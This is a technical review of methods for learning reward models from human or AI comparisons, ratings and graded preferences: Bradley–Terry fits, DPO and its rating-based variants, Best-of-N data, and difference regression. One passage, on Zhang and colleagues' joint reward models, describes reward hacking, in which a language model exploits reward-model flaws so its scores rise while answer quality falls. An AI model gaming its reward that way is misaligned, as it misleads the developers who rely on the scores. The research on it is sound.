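The larger figures may only reflect loose proofs, but no better proof could remove the exponential growth caused by the curse of dimensionality. A set of n comparisons involves at most 2n answers, and even knowing their exact values would leave an error of order n^(−2s/d), by the argument behind the resolution term of Ranking-Regression. With ten features, any method that assumes only smoothness therefore needs billions of comparisons to reach an error of 0.01.

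Networks can still do well when the function has a simple structure. In one simulation, Luo and colleagues trained networks on 16,384 comparisons with ten features, and a wide range of network sizes came close to the lowest loss. The reward depended on a single weighted sum of transformed features, so it was much simpler than a worst-case function.

### Clear preferences

A reward model can have inaccurate scores and still pick the right answer, provided the best answer is well ahead. Luo and colleagues express this as a *margin condition*. For any t between 0 and 1/2, the best answer's chance of beating a given rival may be below 1/2 + t for at most a share of order

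t^(α/(1−α))

of the prompts. A larger α, between 0 and 1, means that fewer prompts have a near-tie at the top. The average loss from picking the highest-scoring answer is then at most of order

(squared error)^(1/(3−2α)).

With a squared error of 0.01 and no margin condition, the bound on the loss is about 0.22. It falls to 0.1 at α = 0.5 and approaches 0.01 as α approaches 1. This improvement applies to any method of estimating the rewards, but it does not change how the squared error depends on d. In a simulation, Luo and colleagues also replaced between 10% and 80% of the preference probabilities with values between 40% and 60%. The losses became larger and more variable as the share of these ambiguous pairs rose.

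The advice to collect clear preferences differs from that of Sun and colleagues, who recommend comparing answers of similar value, because the two papers have different goals. One comparison of a very good answer with a very bad one almost certainly gives the right order, but even thousands may not determine the size of the gap. Clear preferences also don't solve the problem of range, because under the Bradley–Terry model the constant in Luo and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

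### When annotators miss the difference

A near-even split need not mean that two answers are almost equally good. One may contain a subtle error that few annotators notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting attention vary between pairs:

log(p/(1 − p)) = η + b · (true gap).

The multiplier b measures how much of the difference annotators detect, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. Suppose the true gap is 4, b is 0.05 and η is 0. Annotators then choose the better answer 55% of the time, and with more votes, a Bradley–Terry estimate of the gap converges to 0.2 rather than 4.

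Even deciding whether a gap is +δ or −δ, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least 3.24/(bδ)² comparisons, which is 81 in this example. Halving the attention quadruples this number.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. At one noise level, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The better item wins most of the comparisons in every pair, yet Bradley–Terry ranks B above A. When every pair is compared equally often, the fit orders items by their overall win rate, which is 64% for B and 60% for A.

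Xing proves that comparison frequencies alone cannot separate value, attention and default tendencies. Even if all defaults are zero, any values that agree with the majority in every pair can fit the frequencies exactly, given suitable attention levels. This result strengthens the objection of Xu and colleagues. If the noise can differ from pair to pair, noisy comparisons provide no more reliable information about the gaps between values than error-free ones do.

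Bradley–Terry makes one testable prediction, that the log-odds around any cycle (A against B, B against C, C against A) add up to zero. Xing tested this on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models. Cyclic patterns accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The model is not exactly right, but the departure is small. It may not come from inattention, because combining votes from many prompts and voters can also create cycles. Even if the log-odds did add up to zero, the scores could still be wrong, because a consistent preference for some format fits the model perfectly.

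### Which answers to pair

The choice of pairs affects the recovered gaps even when the judge makes no mistakes. A common procedure, *Best-of-N*, generates N answers to a prompt, labels the best one as the winner and pairs it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses a simpler version in which the loser is a separate random answer. This answer is occasionally better than the winner, so the data contain some pairs that look like mistakes by the judge.

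Let F_A be the share of generated answers that are no better than A. If each individual answer is rare, the Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap, or *margin*, of about

(N − 1) · log(F_A/F_B).

For answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the margin is 0.6 when N = 2 and 4.1 when N = 8. The true values affect the margin only through the percentiles. The order is correct, but the size of the gap depends on N and on what else the language model tends to generate. When the loser comes from the same N answers, the labels are never wrong, and only the limits of the reward model stop the gaps from growing indefinitely. For models with bounded scores, the results approach those of the simpler version as N grows.

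Larger margins make the order easier to learn, because estimation errors are less likely to reverse it. But a large N also concentrates the comparisons on the top answers. In the simpler version, both answers come from the bottom half in 12.5% of pairs when N = 2 and in 0.2% when N = 8. This reduces what Pukdee and colleagues call *connectivity*, which is how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter when the model is in use. The margin grows in proportion to N, while their bounds on connectivity contain terms that shrink exponentially with N.

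They therefore recommend a large N when comparisons are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. With real prompts and answers from a Llama model, 2,048 comparisons at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 at N = 2 but required twice as many generated answers. In that experiment, a small N never became more accurate than a large one, possibly because the test pairs did not cover the whole range of answers.

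The margin between two answers also grows when more of the generated answers fall between them in quality. On a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues got the clearest improvement by including more low-scoring answers, which helped separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. Including more high-scoring answers substantially reduced accuracy.

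## Adding ratings to preference data for language models

Ratings could measure how much better one response is than another, which can be inferred from comparisons only by assuming a noise model. Several recent methods therefore add ratings to the comparisons that developers already collect. Some use the ratings to train a reward model, and others to train the language model directly.

### Direct preference optimization

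*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023, merges the fitting of a reward model and the reinforcement learning into a single stage. It relies on a formula for the outcome of the reinforcement learning. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best language model gives answer A with probability

π(A) = π_ref(A) · e^(r_A/β) / Z,

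where π_ref(A) is the starting model's probability, r_A is the score of A, and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r_A = β · log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) + β · log Z.

Any language model therefore has an implied score for every answer, which is high if the model has become more likely to give that answer than the starting model was. For two answers to the same prompt, the terms with Z cancel, and the implied gap is

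u = β · log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

DPO uses this gap in the Bradley–Terry loss. It adjusts the language model to minimise the sum of log(1 + e^(−u)) over all pairs, where A is the preferred answer. It does not need a separate reward model.

With the common choice β = 0.1, a gap of 1 means the odds of A against B have grown by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Small changes in word probabilities can produce this growth, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. For example, raising the probability of each word in a 200-word answer by about 5% is enough.

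### Two ways to add a rating gap

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add a rating gap g to each comparison. This is the rating of the preferred answer minus the rating of the other one. Their first method, *Rating DPO* (RDPO), shifts the DPO loss by this gap:

RDPO loss = log(1 + e^(−(u − (β/β₁)g))).

The parameter β₁ controls how much the method trusts the ratings, with smaller values meaning more trust. Their second method, *maximum-likelihood RDPO* (ML-RDPO), treats the comparison and the rating gap as separate measurements of the same quantity and adds their losses:

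ML-RDPO loss = log(1 + e^(−u)) + (g − u)²/(2V),

where V is the variance of the noise in the rating gap.

Suppose an annotator prefers A to B and rates them 8 and 6, so that g = 2. With β₁ = β and V = 1, the losses are:

| Implied gap u | DPO | RDPO | ML-RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 2.02 |

The DPO loss always falls as the gap u grows, but beyond u = 4 it barely changes. The RDPO loss has the same curve shifted 2 points to the right, so RDPO keeps pushing the answers apart at gaps where DPO has nearly stopped. The ML-RDPO loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.1, because its squared term penalises gaps larger than the ratings imply.

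The methods also differ when annotators disagree. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer A, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 1, while the rating gap is still 2. RDPO settles at a gap of 3, the sum of the two. This is the same as using their average, 1.5, with half the penalty for drifting. ML-RDPO settles at about 1.9, closer to the rating gap, because a rating gap with variance 1 is more informative than a single comparison.

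### What the guarantees promise

Let E_c be the mean squared error of the gaps learned from comparisons, and E_r the mean squared error of the rating gaps. RDPO in effect averages the two sources, with some weight α on the ratings. The error of the average is at most

2 · [(1 − α)²E_c + α²E_r].

The best weight is α = E_c/(E_c + E_r), which RDPO uses when β₁ = β · E_r/E_c. The bound is then 2E_cE_r/(E_c + E_r), which is less than twice the smaller error. For example, if E_c is 0.04 and E_r is 0.01, the ratings get 80% of the weight and the bound is 0.016. If the two errors are unrelated and average zero, the factor of 2 disappears and the error is 0.008, which is lower than that of either source.

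With the right β₁, RDPO therefore does as well as the better source, up to a constant, however inaccurate the other is. Its loss in average value is then at most of order √(C · min{E_c, E_r}), where C is large if the language model could come to favour answers that are rare in the data. But the right β₁ depends on two errors that an analyst rarely knows.

For ML-RDPO with N pairs, the proof by Viano and colleagues bounds the squared error of the gaps by a quantity of order

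min{R² + V, e^(4R)R²} · log|Π| / N.

R is the largest possible reward (the smallest is zero), and |Π| is the number of candidate language models, which measures how flexible the class is. The exponential factor is usual for comparisons, because their information about large reward gaps comes from the rare cases where the worse response wins. Ratings replace this factor with a polynomial. For R = 5 and V = 1, the first term in the braces is 26 and the second is about 12 billion.

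The practical difference is much smaller than these bounds suggest. By the large-sample formula in the previous section, measuring a gap of 5 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 600 comparisons, or 4 rating gaps with V = 1. For two equally good answers, the same precision takes 16 comparisons or 4 rating gaps.

The guarantee for ML-RDPO also depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the rating gap is normally distributed around the true reward gap, with the same variance for every pair. The second is that the error in the rating gap is unrelated to the result of the comparison. Ratings on a short scale violate the first assumption, since two excellent answers may both get the top score even if one is clearly better. The second can fail if the same person gives both judgements, because a single misreading can affect both the rating and the comparison.

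Ratings may also be in different units from rewards. A reward gap of 1 means that 73% of annotators prefer the better answer, but a rating gap of 1 may not. A constant conversion factor does little harm. If every rating gap were twice the reward gap and the ratings dominated, the effect would be the same as halving the penalty for drifting. An uneven distortion, such as the squared values in Ji and colleagues' example, is worse because it changes which gaps look large. RDPO does not assume normal or independent errors, but any such distortion increases E_r and weakens RDPO's guarantee.

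### Tests on three language models

Viano and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr) on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings from GPT-4. They measured how often each model's answers beat GPT-4's on two sets of test prompts, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. The competing methods included three that use only comparisons, one that uses only ratings, and two earlier ones that use both.

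RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations of model and test, and was second or third in the others. ML-RDPO was best for Mistral and Zephyr on AlpacaEval but less consistent elsewhere. RPO, an earlier method that also uses ratings, was best for Llama on AlpacaEval. Nvidia had used RPO with 300,000 examples to train its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model.

The trust parameters had a large effect. Viano and colleagues tried five values of each on Zephyr, whose win rate before training was 15.1%:

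| RDPO, β₁ | Win rate | ML-RDPO, V | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

They used the best values, β₁ = 1/10 and V = 1/100, for Llama and Mistral as well. Since they tuned these values using Zephyr's results on AlpacaEval, the tests on Llama and Mistral are better evidence. Taken literally, V = 1/100 means that rating gaps are accurate to within about 0.1 points, which is hard to believe of any judge. In practice, V is a weight the developer has to tune, and a poor choice can leave the model worse than before training. The choice may also depend on the size of the model. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best β₁ was 1/200, which means trusting the same kind of ratings much more. The theory does not explain this difference.

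To test robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the preferred and rejected answers in 10% or 30% of the training pairs. RDPO's win rate for Llama fell quickly as the share of swapped ratings rose when β₁ was 1/40, but hardly changed when β₁ was 1/10. Adding random noise to the ratings had a similar effect. These results support the theoretical recommendation to rely less on inaccurate ratings, but a developer with real data would not know how many ratings were wrong.

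In another experiment, they removed half the ratings and trained Mistral with ML-RDPO, which still did better than DPO. ML-RDPO can handle missing ratings easily because its loss has separate terms for comparisons and ratings. RDPO needs a rating gap for every pair, so using it requires first training a model on the available ratings to predict the missing ones.

Language models supplied both the ratings and the final verdicts in all these experiments. GPT-4 can apply the same scale to thousands of answers more consistently than a group of annotators might, and Claude may share some of GPT-4's preferences. The preferences in UltraFeedback come from the same source as the ratings, so the independence assumption behind ML-RDPO does not hold there. The experiments show that the size of a rating gap is useful in training, but not that human ratings would help as much.

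### Human ratings and preferences for the same answers

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons from people for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first rated each of two answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

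The two kinds of judgement largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still had an overall preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons added some detail that a five-point scale missed.

The preferences were noisy at first, with agreement of 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then dropped pairs on which those three still differed widely or averaged out to no preference. The corresponding figure for the helpfulness ratings was 0.791. Since this filtering removes disagreement by design, the higher figure for preferences does not show that people compare more reliably than they rate.

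Wang and colleagues used the remaining 7,118 pairs to compare the two training methods on the same prompts and answers. They trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Preferences only, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
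| Preferences only, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then preferences, ignoring strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7% |

Models trained on ratings alone and on strength-weighted preferences alone scored within 0.3 points of each other, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of this size. To combine the two kinds of data, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratings, then continued training it on the preferences. This scored 0.7 points higher than training on ratings alone, but only when the second stage used the strength of the preferences. They then extrapolated the change in the model's weights between the two stages, moving about 1.5 times as far in the same direction, and reached 94.1%, the highest score among more than 140 reward models in October 2024.

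They used this reward model to train a Llama model, which scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, compared with 55.7 before training. That was the top score at the time, though GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. In the main experiments, they did not repeat this training with a reward model that used only one kind of judgement, so the results do not show that combining the two kinds caused the improvement.

The combined reward model also lost the scale that ratings provide. The model trained only on ratings gives scores between about 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. After training on preferences and extrapolation, the combined model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and could only be compared between answers to the same prompt. Starting from ratings helped the model learn the order of the answers, but the second stage did nothing to preserve the rating values. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend models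 trained on ratings for filtering data by an absolute standard.

### One model with two outputs

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train a reward model on comparisons and ratings together by attaching two linear layers to the same language model. One layer learns from comparisons and gives a single score, while the other predicts ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss and the squared error of the predicted ratings. The two layers share only the language model's features, so the comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts and answers.

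Both outputs became more accurate in every setting that they tested on RewardBench:

| Base model | Comparisons | Ratings | Preference score, trained alone → jointly | Predicted ratings, trained alone → jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 20,000 from people | 64.2% → 71.0% | 55.8% → 65.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 240,000 from GPT-4 | 68.2% → 72.8% | 50.6% → 63.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 20,000 from people | 68.5% → 77.8% | 66.0% → 79.9% |
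| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 240,000 from GPT-4 | 76.3% → 79.8% | 76.3% → 80.7% |

For both base models, 40,000 comparisons with 20,000 human ratings gave a more accurate preference score than 400,000 comparisons alone. This suggests that ratings can replace many comparisons, but the ratings came from a carefully annotated dataset, so some of the benefit may come from the data's quality rather than its format. A 7-billion-parameter model also scored 89.0%, compared with 88.8% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings. The paper's abstract highlights this as a win for the smaller model, but it is better described as a tie, which is still a good result for a model a tenth of the size.

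Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a language model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model, so its scores rise while the quality of its answers falls. They trained Gemma 2B reward models on one set of prompts and used them on another, both for reinforcement learning and to pick the best of up to 405 answers. As a proxy for true quality, they used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on a large set of human preferences.

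The joint model's choices improved steadily by this standard as optimisation became stronger. The strongest earlier method, which also trains the reward model to generate text, improved during reinforcement learning but chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Averaging the scores of two separate models, one trained on comparisons and one on ratings, worked well for reinforcement learning but did worse than the comparison model alone when choosing among many answers, because the rating model was too inaccurate.

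In the joint model, the preference score alone worked about as well as an average of both outputs. The ratings therefore helped mostly by improving the shared features, and a developer could discard the rating layer after training. The paper's theory gives a related explanation, which is that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average rating. But the guarantee includes an unknown allowance for error, and could be meaningless if that allowance is large.

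The benefit of ratings in reducing reward hacking was less clear with a stronger base model. When Zhang and colleagues used Mistral 7B on the unfamiliar prompts, even the model trained only on comparisons showed no clear reward hacking, although the joint model still did better. And since quality was judged by another reward model, an answer that exploited a flaw shared by the judge and the trained reward model would count as an improvement.

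### Graded preferences

A graded preference, such as "slightly better", falls between a comparison and a rating. It describes the size of the difference between two answers without rating either on its own. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators for Llama 3 used four levels of preference, but training merged the top two and ignored pairs labeled with the other two.

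There are at least three ways to use the grades. A *margin* subtracts a number m from the gap inside the Bradley–Terry loss, with a larger m for stronger preferences. RDPO makes the same shift with a rating gap, and *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses it for reward models trained on scientists' ratings of research ideas. A *weight* multiplies the loss by m, so strong preferences count more but do not require a particular gap. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, weighting raised the accuracy of a model trained only on preferences from 91.5% to 92.7%, while a margin made no difference.

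The third way is a *soft label*. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. The loss for such a pair is

0.75 · log(1 + e^(−u)) + 0.25 · log(1 + e^u),

which is smallest at u = log 3, or about 1.1. An ordinary comparison has no such target and always favours a larger gap. The target still depends on the noise model, because only the Bradley–Terry formula turns 75% into a gap of 1.1.

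Soft labels reduce noise if they are correct on average. Suppose 75% of people prefer A. A yes-or-no judgement from one random person is 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.19 around the true share. If every annotator instead reports that A is "slightly better", and this counts as 0.75, the label has no variance. Liu and colleagues prove that the standard bound on a reward model's error is never worse with soft labels that are correct on average than with yes-or-no labels.

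They tested this by training small models on labels with different numbers of levels. Accuracy on RewardBench, which differed from the training data, was as follows:

| Labels | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact preference probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie option. On pairs similar to the training data, the differences were all below one percentage point. Liu and colleagues generated the grades from a larger reward model's scores rather than collecting them from people, and they made the grades correct on average. The experiment therefore could not test whether people's grades are correct on average. If annotators say "slightly better" whenever they are unsure, their grades would be wrong on average, and the estimated gaps would be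 wrong even with unlimited data.

### When ratings are scarce

Ranking-Regression and CLR are most useful when there are few ratings and many comparisons, but the studies of language models provide little evidence about that case. The table shows how many ratings each study used.

| Study | Ratings | Test of scarce ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Viano and colleagues, main experiments | A gap for every pair | No |
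| Viano and colleagues, missing ratings | A gap for half the pairs | Partly |
| Wang and colleagues | Both answers in every pair | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, accuracy tests | 50 or 60 per 100 comparisons | Partly |
| Liu and colleagues | None, but a grade for every pair | No |

One rating for every two comparisons is a much higher ratio than in the earlier examples, which had 100 ratings for 10,000 comparisons. The joint models of Zhang and colleagues come closest in design, since their two datasets can be separate and of any size. A direct test would keep the comparisons fixed and vary the number of human ratings from a few dozen to one for every answer.

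The available theory does not fill this gap either. For ML-RDPO with m rating gaps and n comparisons, Viano and colleagues bound the squared error by a quantity of order

min{(R² + V)/m, e^(4R)R²/n} · log|Π|.

ML-RDPO's guarantee is only the better of the bounds for ratings alone and comparisons alone. For a linear reward with d weights, log|Π| is roughly proportional to d, so the first term behaves like d/m. CLR's bound of 1/m + d/n is much better when ratings are scarce, because the comparisons determine the direction of the weight vector and the ratings only have to determine its length. ML-RDPO may benefit in a similar way in practice, but its guarantee does not show this.

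## Comparisons within one prompt: what they cancel and what they lose

Annotators normally compare two of an AI system's answers to the same prompt. They can say which of two explanations of inflation is better, but they would struggle to say whether an explanation of inflation is better than a birthday poem. Preference data therefore consist of many short rankings, one per prompt and often only two answers long, but Ranking-Regression needs a single long ranking.

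Reward models trained on comparisons also have this gap, because their training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same number to every score for a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. Since that number can differ from prompt to prompt, comparisons leave one unknown constant for each prompt, not just one overall.

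A linear function shared by all prompts removes only part of this uncertainty. If one of its features is the prompt's difficulty, that feature has the same value for both answers and cancels from the difference. Comparisons then provide no information about its weight, so ratings have to determine both that weight and the overall scale.

### Ranking-Regression with separate rankings

Suppose there are J separate rankings, and ranking i contains n_i items, of which m_i have ratings. For this case Xu and colleagues give the error bound

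m₁^(-2/3) + … + m_J^(-2/3) + (n₁ + … + n_J)^(-2s/d),

apart from constants and logarithms. The last term depends on the total number of items, because the nearest neighbour of a new item can come from any ranking. But each ranking still needs its own ratings.

With many rankings, the printed sum is far too large. For 1,000 prompts with eight ratings each, every rating term is 1/4 and the sum is 250. If the true values lie between −1 and 1, predicting 0 for everything already has an error of at most 1. As in the earlier example with ten batches, an average weighted by the size of each ranking should be enough. With n items in total, it is

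(n₁/n) · m₁^(-2/3) + … + (n_J/n) · m_J^(-2/3).

In the example this weighted average is 0.25. Reducing it to 0.01 would still take 1,000 ratings for every prompt, or a million in all.

For prompts with only two answers, calculating the error directly is more informative than using these rates. Isotonic regression averages the two ratings if they contradict the comparison and otherwise leaves them unchanged. With normally distributed noise, this reduces the mean squared error of the ratings by a quarter when the answers are equally good, and by less when they are not. In this setting, Ranking-Regression is hardly better than using ratings alone, because its large gains came from using a ranking to correct ratings with others from anywhere in the feature space.

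### Training on ratings or on their differences

Losing the constant for each prompt can also be an advantage. An annotator might rate two answers 7 and 5, but mark everything 3 points lower on a harder question and rate two equally good answers 4 and 2. The difference is 2 in both cases. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study when an analyst who has ratings should train on their differences instead.

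Their data consist of N_x random prompts with N_a rated answers each, or N = N_x · N_a ratings in total. The average rating of answer a to prompt x is

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x),

where f belongs to the class of functions that the analyst fits. The shift b(x) affects all answers to a prompt equally and can take any form, including one that the class cannot represent.

*Rating regression* (Lee and colleagues call it value regression) chooses the function with the smallest squared error on the ratings. *Difference regression* chooses the function with the smallest squared error on the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt, and b(x) cancels in those differences. We can do this without listing the pairs by subtracting each prompt's average error from its individual errors and minimizing the squares of the results.

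One of their constructions shows how a shift can mislead rating regression. On a scale from 0 to 8, it might look like this:

| Prompt | Average rating, careful answer | Average rating, quick answer | Share of careful answers in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 | 6 | 25% |
| Hard | 1 | 0 | 75% |

Careful answers are a point better on both prompts. But most careful answers in the data are for the hard prompt, so their overall average is 2.5, compared with 4.5 for quick answers. Suppose the analyst is choosing between two functions that ignore the prompt. The first scores careful answers 1 and quick answers 0, which is the correct difference, and the second scores each type by its overall average. The second fits the ratings better, with a mean squared error of 6.75 against 18, so rating regression selects it, and it scores the quick answer higher every time. Difference regression selects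 the first, because the second predicts a difference of −2 where the difference in the data is 1. With at least two answers per prompt, ten random prompts are enough for difference regression to select the correct function more than 99% of the time.

The mistake depends on using functions that cannot distinguish easy prompts from hard ones. Reward models take the prompt as input, so they can learn some of the shift, and the harm should be smaller in practice.

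### Why differencing removes the bias

Lee and colleagues first assume that the analyst chooses from a finite number G of functions. Let ε be the smallest mean squared error of any of these functions in fitting the average ratings, F their largest absolute value, R_max the largest possible rating and σ² the noise variance. The bounds below apply to the error that remains after subtracting each prompt's average, since only differences between answers affect which answer the analyst chooses. They omit all constants except the 2 in front of ε.

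| Method | Error bound |
|---|---|
| Rating regression | 2ε + [(F² + F·R_max)/N_x + σ²/N] · log G |
| Difference regression | [F²/N_x + (F·R_max + σ²)/N] · log G |

The term 2ε does not shrink as the data grow. One ε is the error of the best available function, and the other comes from the proof's bound on the extra error from choosing a function using limited data. Dividing this term by N_x would make the bound false. In the example with careful and quick answers, rating regression converges to a function with an error of about 1.7, which more prompts do not reduce.

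Difference regression also makes better use of several answers per prompt. With F = 1, R_max = 10 and 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each, the term F·R_max contributes 0.01 to the first bound and 0.0006 to the second, ignoring log G. Both bounds still contain F²/N_x, because more answers to the same prompts provide no information about new prompts.

Comparing answers to the same prompt cancels only a shift that affects them all equally. If annotators used just half of the scale on hard prompts, the differences between ratings there would also be halved. Lee and colleagues prove that when the misfit can depend on the answers, no method can avoid a worst-case loss of order √(Cε), where C is large if good answers may be rare in the data.

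### When differencing adds noise

For linear functions with d weights, the main noise term is σ²d/N for rating regression and σ²d_C/N for difference regression, where d_C is the number of directions in which the features of answers to the same prompt can differ, so it is at most d. Rating regression again has extra terms for misfit. A sharper bound in the appendix shows that rating regression can have less noise when there is no shift, even though the bounds above are never worse for difference regression.

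Suppose an ordinary answer is worth w, an answer that cites a source is worth 2w, and one answer in 100 cites a source. Every rating helps to estimate w, but the difference between two answers helps only when exactly one of them cites a source, which happens in 2% of pairs. With many answers per prompt, the variance of the estimate is about 100 times as large under difference regression as under rating regression. The advantage of rating regression depends on knowing that ordinary answers are worth exactly w, and even a modest shift from that value could cancel the advantage.

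Differencing also uses up the equivalent of one rating per prompt to estimate the shift. That is half of the information about noise-free values when a prompt has two ratings, and an eighth when it has eight.

Lee and colleagues varied both effects in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight rated answers to each. The answers fell into two groups, and the better group depended on the prompt. For each prompt, the data came mostly from one group. The table shows the loss from rating regression minus the loss from difference regression, so a positive number means difference regression did better. The true values had a typical size of 1, and the column headings give the typical size of the shift.

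| Share of answers from the rarer group | No shift | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.016 | +0.198 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.005 |

If the rarer group appeared at all, differencing did at most 0.004 worse than rating regression and up to 0.249 better, so it was the safer choice. If the rarer group never appeared, the differences contained no information about which group was better, and rating regression did much better. Lee and colleagues also tried a weighted mixture of the two losses, choosing the weight whose fit best predicted held-out differences. The mixture did nearly as well as the better method except in the 0% row, where the held-out differences lacked the same information.

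They then used 1,000 real prompts, with 1,000 answers to each from a small Llama model and ratings from three existing reward models. They fitted linear functions of 3,072 features on 800 of the prompts and used them to choose answers to the other 200. With 64 or more rated answers per prompt, difference regression had a lower loss than rating regression under all three reward models. At 512 answers, its loss was 10% to 24% lower. Few developers have even 64 ratings for one prompt. The ratings also came from models rather than people, so the size of the shifts in human ratings remains unknown. In a further test on 100 competition mathematics problems, the pairwise method did better with two kinds of model (16% against 15% correct, and 13% against 10%), but these gaps are too small to distinguish from chance.

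### Two models that each win on one prompt

Unlike difference regression, a comparison keeps only the direction of each difference, not its size. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that without the size, it can be impossible to choose the better of two models.

Their proof needs only two prompts. Suppose models A and B behave identically except that A gives the better answer to a medical question and B writes the better birthday greeting. Two developers agree on both of these judgements but value the improvements differently:

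| | Gain from A's medical answer | Gain from B's greeting | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10 | 1 | A |
| Second developer | 1 | 2 | B |

Both developers give the same response to every comparison of two answers to one prompt, so their datasets are identical. Any algorithm that uses only those data must return the same model to both, and that model will be wrong for one of them. More comparisons of this kind cannot help.

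The earlier example used an assistant that randomly gives answer A half the time and C the other half to show that order is not enough, but here both models can be completely predictable. The proof requires a trade-off, since a model that combined A's medical answer with B's greeting would satisfy both developers. Training seems to involve such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

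They also show that two sets of values always lead a developer to the same choice between models exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant for each prompt. The constants don't affect the choice because every model must answer the same prompts. Differencing removes these constants, so it loses nothing needed to choose a model, although predicting the ratings themselves would require them. The multiple must be the same for all prompts, but comparisons allow it to vary from prompt to prompt.

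### Asking what an improvement is worth

To measure the size of improvements, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators which of two answers they preferred and the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The annotators didn't actually pay. The dataset contains more than 25,000 such judgements, some of which measured value relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. Annotators reported that naming an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per comparison. In a small separate test, they agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

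Whitfill and Slocum rescaled each annotator's amounts to the same spread and trained language models with a version of DPO that trains the implied gap between two answers to match the stated amount. They compared this version with ordinary DPO in three experiments.

In each of the most direct test's 401 trials, an annotator judged two models' answers to three prompts on which they differed, then said which model was better overall. The method with amounts favoured a model the annotator liked at least as well as the other in 90.3% of trials, against 83.3% for DPO. The two methods favoured different models in only 48 trials. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, so the gap may be somewhat inflated.

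In the second experiment, a reward model supplied exact gaps, and training on them gave a 50% higher average reward than training on the winners alone. This shows how much gap sizes could help if people reported them without error.

The third used the human amounts to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

| Measure | DPO | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
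| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

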